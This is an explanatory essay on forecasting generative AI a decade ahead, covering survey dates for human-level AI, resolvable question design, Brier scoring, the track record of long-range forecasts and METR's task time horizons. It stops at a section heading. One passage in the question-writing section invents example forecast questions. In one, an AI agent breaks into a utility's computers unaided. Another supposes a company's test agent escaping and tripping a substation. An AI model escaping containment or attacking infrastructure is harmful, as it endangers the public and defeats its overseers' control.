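# Forecasting generative AI ten years ahead: methods, track record and limits

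## What a ten-year forecast of generative AI has to predict

Generative AI is software that learns from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images, sound or actions. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Newer systems include agents, programs that use the same kind of model to carry out long tasks by working with other software.

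As of December 2026, these systems have done some things that no person had managed. On 28 August OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine reports that the proof has passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the prime numbers, as Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. Programming has changed too. In January the head of Anthropic's coding agent said that AI now generates "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI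 Timeline* (2026). The systems' skills are uneven, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 57.9% on a test of working at the command line, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

After that model's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI is artificial general intelligence, very roughly a machine as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society points out, so nobody can show whether they are right. A forecast for 2036 in the same terms would also be untestable, and people might not notice the problem for ten years.

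### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three things an AI forecast can predict. Capability means that a system can do something for the first time, perhaps only inside the company that developed it. Deployment means that people use it in ordinary products and work. Transformation begins when its effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

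The Navier–Stokes proof shows how far apart capability, deployment and transformation can be. AI plainly has the capability, yet two weeks after the announcement mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. Anthropic's use of AI to write its code is an example of deployment, but in a firm unusually keen to use AI. The evidence for transformation is newer and more limited, though Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI has begun to disrupt the workforce, affecting young workers first.

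Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The computer scientist is predicting when a capability will arrive, and the economist when it will transform the economy. Earlier technologies such as factory electrification took decades after adoption to have an economic effect. Which date matters depends on who is using the forecast. A ministry of education can wait for signs in the labour market, but a security service can't, because a single determined user could do harm with a dangerous capability.

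### Why one survey gives both 2047 and 2116

This doesn't resolve every large disagreement. It fails to reconcile one of the best-known pairs of numbers in the field, although it looks as if it should.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

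The survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 are both about capability, since both definitions contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". This rules out the explanation in Sarma and colleagues' summary, which is that the 2116 date is about deployment because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The two dates are also for nearly the same event, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do the whole occupation.

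Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Chance differences between the two groups are an unlikely explanation, because the organisers assigned questions at random, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about occupations, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. That leaves differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. It is plausible that thinking of such a job led them to give later dates, but nobody has shown that this causes the gap.

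A smaller inconsistency in the same survey supports the same conclusion. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. These are logically the same question, but the people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves. The 2047 figure is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, not a date on which researchers agree. The curves are more useful for 2036 than either headline date. They give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2036 is somewhere between the two. They give the full automation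 of labour a 10% chance only by 2037, so its chance by 2036 is below 10%. Forecasts by other methods have since moved earlier, but any such number still depends on the exact wording of the question.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

"Where will AI be in ten years?" is too vague to have an answer that two people could check. To make it checkable, a forecaster has to specify an event, a threshold, a date and a person or body who decides the outcome. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, adds a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitely if the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so Metaculus suggests splitting it into questions that pass, such as whether the dollar will lose its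 place as the leading reserve currency.

AGI can be treated the same way. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, from 2020, defines it as a single system that can pass a particular kind of Turing test (conversing so that judges take it for a person), score 90% on a set of language puzzles, match a good student on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Hardly anybody means this by general intelligence. Criteria that an outsider can check are nearly always narrower than the idea behind them, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the forecast dates on such sites too early.

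Who decides whether a forecast came true matters more than beginners expect. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. Before either was solved, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, economists and others whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The panel included 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One of them, Dan Mayland, explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counted as solved when the Clay Institute recognized the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years,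 and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were about 20%.

AI has now helped to solve two of the problems, but neither solution counts yet under the question as written. The two-year wait means the answer for 2027 will be "no". The answer for 2030 depends on whether journals publish the proofs, whether mathematicians have the patience to check very long proofs, and how the institute applies rules that predate AI. Its president says it has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. The answer would also change with the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently"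 and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof would probably not qualify, because Alpöge supplied the opening strategy. OpenAI's proof might qualify once a journal publishes it.

The table applies the four parts to two vague questions, one about capability and one about security. The thresholds are invented for illustration.

| | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | Will AI be able to do skilled manual work? | Will AI make cyberattacks much worse? |
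| Event | A robot under the control of an AI model wires new houses, and no person handles the wiring or steers the robot | An AI agent breaks into a utility's computers without human direction and cuts off electricity or water |
| Threshold | Nine houses out of ten pass the normal electrical inspection at the first attempt | At least 100,000 people lose supply for at least 24 hours |
| Date | By 31 December 2036 | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036 |
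| Who decides | The official inspection records; failing those, three inspectors whom the national trade body picks | A finding that the national cybersecurity agency publishes by the end of 2037; failing that, three outside investigators whom the forecasting site picks |

Both versions still have the kinds of weaknesses described in Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*. One of its examples is a question about deaths from an incident in the South China Sea, which was meant to measure military tension but could be settled by a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat. Similarly, a company's test agent that escaped and tripped a substation by mistake would count in the right-hand column, though the author had attackers in mind. The answer to the wiring question may depend on whether any firm bothers to submit ten houses for inspection, which is weak evidence about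 what robots can do. Small differences in thresholds can also matter too much, since "100% of jobs" and "99.999% of jobs" may have very different dates because of a few odd occupations that nobody cares about. And no single event can represent "much worse", so a serious forecaster would add questions on, for example, yearly losses or how quickly attackers exploit a newly published flaw.

### Point, probability and conditional forecasts

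A point forecast gives one value, such as "HLMI in 2047". It is easy to remember but omits most of what the forecaster believes, including, here, a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2027. A probability forecast gives the probability of an outcome that can be checked ("30% by the end of 2036") or spreads the probability over all possible dates. Only a probability forecast makes sense at ten years, because most of the information is in how widely the probability is spread.

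Conditional forecasts give the probability of one event if another happens. Sarma and colleagues want more of them, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% forecast whether a given policy would change that probability. But a conditional forecast doesn't show that one event causes the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains this problem with elections and the economy, and it also applies to AI policy. Suppose a forecaster says that serious AI-run cyberattacks by 2036 are more likely if governments tighten their controls on AI by 2030. That may be correct without being an argument against controls, since governments are most likely to tighten them when attacks are already rising. The official wants a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the controls would make with everything else equal. Causal forecasts are harder to produce and much harder to check,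 because we can only observe what happens with the controls or without them, not both.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the missing feedback

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Someone who gives each of a hundred events a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. The usual remedy is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is her average score over many questions.

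In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, as Astral Codex Ten reports. If a computer-checked proof counts, that forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. Had no proof come, it would have scored (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 either way. For comparison, superforecasters averaged 0.081 on one leaderboard in October 2025 and the model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 is on course to score 0.0004. The same autumn in mathematics thus produces a very bad score and a very good one, largely because of who decides what "solve" means.

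The formula rewards a forecaster for stating the probability she believes. If the true chance is q and she states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can influence only the first term, which is smallest when she states what she believes and her belief is correct.

Judging a forecaster takes many answers, because even one who is right to say 5% will get a Brier score of 0.9025 about one time in twenty. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of ten independent events. Four or more will still happen about one time in eight, by luck. With a hundred events, forty happening would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Many answers about AI provide less evidence than this because they are not independent. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that the many recent underestimates of AI amount to one big correlated mistake. By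 the same reasoning, a hundred correct answers about 2036 might amount to one lucky guess about the general pace of progress.

The result of a ten-year forecast comes too late to help the people who relied on it. A forecast made in December 2026 is scored in December 2036, long after they have built a power station or written a law. A forecaster has time for three or four such rounds in a working life. Researchers have measured skill over much shorter periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters were as reliable at 300 days, about a twelfth of ten years, as ordinary forecasters were at 60.

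Some questions will never get an answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that relies on a news outlet which then closes. A longer horizon leaves more chances for this to happen. The 2020 definition of AGI relies on the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 as "Ambiguous".

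A partial remedy is to also ask forecasters about nearer dates. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest task time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 80% success. The longest was 1.5 hours in April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These forecasts can be scored within weeks, soon enough for the forecasters to adjust their expectations for 2030, though accuracy over eight months is weak evidence of accuracy over ten years.

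## How forecasts a decade or more ahead have fared

The many old forecasts about AI help show how wrong a forecast for 2036 could be. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

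People remember these predictions because they failed, which makes them poor evidence of how AI forecasts usually turn out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes similarly selective use of examples in the wider debate, where people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient and skeptics list a few flops.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

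Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, started with a database of 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950 and selected the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions by experts put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of horizons as the rest.

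The joke that AI is always twenty years away rests largely on this pattern, but the pattern is weaker than the joke suggests. Only a third of the experts chose that range, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call this weak evidence that experts prefer it. The sample also favours people who like to publish dates. It counts a survey of many researchers as one prediction, at the median, with the same weight as a single journalist's prediction. This weighting matters because one survey suggests that most computer scientists in the 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Where someone had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligence, Armstrong treated that date as a prediction of human-level AI.

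Forecasters can keep predicting that a breakthrough is the same number of years away without reasoning badly. Suppose, to use an invented number, that someone thinks each year brings a 3.4% chance of the decisive breakthrough. In 1970 she gives it a 50% chance of happening within twenty years. If it hasn't happened by 1990, she can logically make the same forecast again.

More damagingly, the experts' dates often differed by fifty years and looked just like the non-experts' dates. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because people develop good judgement where they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever had that kind of feedback on a date for human-level AI. The disagreement shows that most of the experts must be wrong, but measuring how wrong requires forecasts that can now be checked against what happened. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of such forecasts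 among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The best available set comes from a 2016 survey.

### The 2016 survey, ten years on

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016. The researchers contacted were all authors at two leading conferences, and 21% responded. The survey was the first in the series that later produced the dates of 2047 and 2116. Besides HLMI, it covered a few occupations and 32 narrower tasks, with each task given to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

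The scoring depends on how the questions were worded. A task was "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. An occupation counted as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, as in the later surveys, so a forecast about truck driving could be right even if no haulage firm had replaced its drivers.

The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. No official body rules on whether these milestones have been met, so the third column is a matter of judgement.

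| Milestone and condition | 50% year | Feasible in December 2026? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Doubtful: robots fold clothes, but nobody has clearly shown that they match the employee's speed | Too fast |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual, for most texts and popular languages | 2024 | Yes, since about 2023 or 2024 | Small |
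| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Yes, since 2023 | About three years too slow |
| Drive a truck (occupation) | 2027 | In part: driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, on set routes | Not yet due |
| Work as a retail salesperson (occupation) | 2031 | No, not the whole job | Not yet due |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Unclear: only a publisher and a great many buyers could settle it | Possibly too slow |
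| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | 2050 | Yes, since 2025 | About 25 years too slow |
| Work as a surgeon (occupation) | 2053 | No: research robots have done parts of operations on animal organs | Not yet due |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, and think up the theorems too | 2059 | Proving them, yes; thinking them up unaided, less clear | Probably more than 30 years too slow |

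The largest errors are in mathematics, where progress was much faster than the researchers expected. In the median answers listed by Levermore (2023), respondents who named years gave AI only a 10% chance of winning the Putnam by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. It is harder to judge whether the milestone for research mathematics has been met. The proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis are well beyond what most top journals require, but Alpöge supplied the opening strategy for one of them, and both problems were famous long before AI was applied to them. A strict judge could therefore still say the milestone has not been met, though hardly anyone would now defend the 2059 forecast.

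The researchers also expected AI to take somewhat longer to meet the essay condition than it did. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore writes that he thinks GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, meets it, though he had not looked into it in depth.

The overly optimistic forecasts were mostly about robots and games. The median answers gave a 90% chance that AI would fold laundry by 2026, and a 90% chance that it would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds by 2022. By Levermore's reckoning, neither had happened by February 2023. The Angry Birds result may be unfair to the forecasters, because they were asked whether a well-funded lab could do it, and none may have tried. Levermore could only check what labs had publicly done, so his scoring makes the researchers look more over-optimistic than they were.

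Judging by his totals, though, the researchers' sense of the overall pace looked about right in 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, and their probabilities had implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse, at about 0.27, if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to come 1.5 times sooner.

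The researchers did less well at predicting which tasks would come first. They did know something about the order, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks. But a forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and gave every task the same 31% chance, would have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). This comparison is a little harsh, because the 31% comes from hindsight and Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down. Still, their knowledge of individual tasks improved their score little once their overconfident misses were counted.

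The results have not changed much since. In 2016 the combined forecast gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. Eight of those 20 were on Levermore's list by February 2023, and translation and essay writing bring the total to at least ten. Ten is the minimum we would expect if the probabilities were sound. The average error is small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it is a poor guide to how accurate the forecast is for any particular task.

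Later surveys show how hard it was for forecasters to correct their errors along the way. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the 50% date for HLMI at 2059, barely earlier than the 2061 given in 2016. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved to 2047. Yet of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15, as they did for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. Part of this may be an artefact, because the question only allows future dates, even for tasks that AI has already mastered.

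### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

One survey in one field is limited evidence, so it would be good to compare it with forecasts in other fields. On behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser searched for studies that had scored large sets of forecasts made ten years or more ahead, and commissioned a new one. His main finding was that it's difficult to learn much from any of them.

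Vagueness is the most common obstacle to checking long-range forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 370.

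Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to evaluate. Forecasters in these exercises seldom gave probabilities, so a person who was right half the time may have been badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. There is usually no simple baseline to compare them with, and anyone can be right nearly always by sticking to easy questions. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard. High accuracy percentages therefore need a close look, as two of the best-known ones show, though these problems don't mean that long-range forecasts are bad.

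Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army rated how far each statement had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76. But Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with about 38% of those for six to ten years ahead.

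Most of the gap probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, or three years either way for a ten-year forecast. Kott and Perconti required only that some developed country had the technology working, on sale or in experimental use by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2005. Under the stricter rule, the 2016 survey's date for essay writing barely passes and its date for the Putnam fails badly. Under the looser rule, a forecast that AI would match the Putnam's best students by 2050 is correct. Planners who have to decide when to act need the stricter rule, under which forecasts of ten years or more have a much worse record.

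There are other reasons to discount the 0.76. Kott and Perconti removed the caveats from the original statements, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Their list also contains contradictory forecasts about whether aircraft would carry laser weapons, so if one was right, another had to be wrong. Most seriously, they did not count the technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation, since failing to foresee an enemy's weapon harms an army as much as waiting for a weapon that never comes.

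The difference between types of technology is more robust. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, protection and weapons averaged 0.65. A 2002 study by Richard Albright, which Kott and Perconti cite, found a similar difference in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to a trend that forecasters could already see in 1967, as computing got steadily cheaper and more powerful. The 2016 survey fits this pattern in one respect, because AI has managed most tasks that need only information on time or early but has been late on some that need a robot's hands.

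### Borders and bombs at 25 years

The most careful test of long-range probabilities is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of about twenty possible nuclear powers would openly declare and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders and secessions.

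Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since borders and nuclear status change slowly but do change. Over 25 years the event happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. The first column of Brier scores below shows the comparison method, which uses the true average frequency as the forecast probability for every case. Nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

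| Subject and horizon | Average frequency for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People beat the comparison method in every row, even at 25 years. This refutes the claim that nobody can foresee anything political a decade ahead. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no difference to those about borders. On average, specialists gave a probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. For border changes the figures were 37% and 14%, so the specialists had thought most of the changes that occurred were unlikely.

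Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The groups were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the scale offered nothing between 0 and 10%, so 65% of answers were zero. The period was also calm. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came. If one had, they would have scored worse on that subject, at about 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, which are often what security planners most want to know about.

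The forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this formula does. Anybody can check a forecast about 2036 for the same error. With AI the risk may well rise or fall over time, but someone who gives nearly the same probability for 2031 and 2036 should be able to explain why most of the risk falls in the first five years.

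These results may apply better to some questions about AI than to others. A nuclear programme takes many years and leaves visible traces, and specialists know what to look for. Some questions about AI in 2036 are similar, such as which countries will be able to make advanced chips. Questions about what a new model will be able to do are less similar. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that change slowly, whereas AI has changed quickly.

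### What a forecaster in December 2016 would have had to foresee

A forecaster in 2016 had some strong hints. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March, and Google had just begun to use neural networks for translation. But to describe the AI of 2026 in any detail, the forecaster would have needed to anticipate at least four later developments.

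In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words in a passage at once and learns which words are relevant to each other. It suited the available chips well, and nearly all leading language models since have used it or a close variant. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's errors fall as its size, training data and compute grow. The improvement was regular enough to give companies a reason to spend enormous sums on larger models.

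ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was a different kind of surprise. Developers had been able to use similar models for months. The free chat window was new, and OpenAI's own staff later said that the response astonished them. A forecaster could have predicted the capability exactly and still have missed when the public, investors and governments would begin to care.

A month earlier, the US government had restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. There was a precedent for this, although it may look like the least predictable of the four because it depended on a political decision. In 2015 the United States had stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. Someone in December 2016 could reasonably have put a fair probability on wider controls within ten years, without knowing their date or design.

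Suppose, purely for illustration, that our forecaster had been unusually perceptive and had given each of the four developments a 25% chance, and that the four were independent. The chance of all four happening would then have been 0.25⁴, or about one in 250. Any forecast for the decade that included all four would have deserved almost no confidence, even if it later proved correct.

Yet the 2016 survey respondents didn't know about the transformer either, and their date for essay writing was off by only about three years. They didn't need to know which design would succeed, because if Google's researchers had never thought of the transformer, somebody might have reached much the same result with another design, perhaps later. A forecast of a broad outcome is more likely to be right than a detailed story of how it happens, because its probability includes every route to that outcome.

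### Popper's argument and the regularity of trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no amount of skill would let us predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our knowledge will grow. His support for the second premise is close to a point of logic, because if we could work out today what we will first discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. Popper thought this also applied to calculating machines, since no predictor can foresee its own future results.

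The argument is persuasive in the case of the transformer. Anyone who could have described the transformer in December 2016, in enough detail to know what it would do, would have invented it six months before it was published. The same must be true of whatever idea matters most in 2031.

But the second premise is ambiguous. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery without making it, yet that doesn't rule out predicting that a discovery will come, or roughly what it will allow people to do. The superforecaster Dan Mayland could put a 40% chance on a solution to a Millennium Problem by 2030 without being able to solve one himself. Popper accepted part of this, saying that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction and that economists, for instance, could predict what would happen under given conditions.

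Grace and colleagues defend their 2016 survey with the usual argument that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress over longer periods has been strikingly regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. A plausible explanation is that thousands of engineers work on many ideas at once, and although most of the ideas fail, each year's successes average out to steady progress. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which they think is much harder to predict.

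Some evidence for the reply comes from economics, where the series are long enough to test it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tests six simple statistical models on 136 annual series, covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. The models forecast each series up to 50 years ahead from various points in the past. They used only the earlier values of that series, so they had no information about inventions, wars or elections. Well-calibrated forecasts were possible up to 25 years ahead, but not at 50. Such forecasts may be too wide to be useful, but they show that a forecaster can sometimes judge her own uncertainty correctly 25 years ahead.

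The reply has limits. People choose their examples of regular progress after the fact, and they leave out technologies whose steady improvement stopped after a few years. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs grind or insight. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, and asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would solve it. It was solved in 2026, largely by a computer program that had taken years of grind to produce.

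A trend in one quantity does not by itself predict what people will be able to do with it. Someone who predicted in 2016 exactly how much compute the largest models of 2026 would use would still have had to guess whether that was enough to write an essay or win the Putnam. In the 2016 survey, just over forty experts estimated a date for each task. Their estimates were off by about three years for the essay and about 25 years for the Putnam.

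## Extending measured trends for ten years

The most common way to make a numerical forecast of AI in 2036 is to measure how fast something has grown and assume that it will keep growing at the same rate. Done properly, this takes six steps. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a growth rate to its past values, and tests whether that rate changed. She then projects the rate forward, widens the error band to suit the horizon, and checks that the inputs driving the growth can keep growing. Many published charts only fit a line and project it. Skipping the other steps does little harm over a few months but a great deal over ten years.

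### Choosing a measure that will not run out

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, and they are informative only while models get some questions right and others wrong. Once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and a better model can't score noticeably higher. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions have turned up in the training data of the models being tested. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI in 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for it. Progress on one test also doesn't predict progress on the next. Someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated those for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension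 would take off after 2016.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tries to get round this with a scale that has no top. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% task time horizon, which is the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

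P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% task time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% task time horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives 80%. If b were 1 (an invented value), it would be a quarter of the 50% figure.

The number describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The people who set the times had little background in each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks METR gave it at roughly its limiting length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

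The research group Epoch AI deals with saturation in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability, much as an exam board compares candidates who sat different papers. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one link the two, so the index can remain useful after any single benchmark saturates. However, its points have no natural meaning. A minister could not tell what a forecast 100-point rise in the ECI would mean in practice, whereas "a task that takes a programmer a month" at least describes a piece of work.

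### Fitting the growth rate

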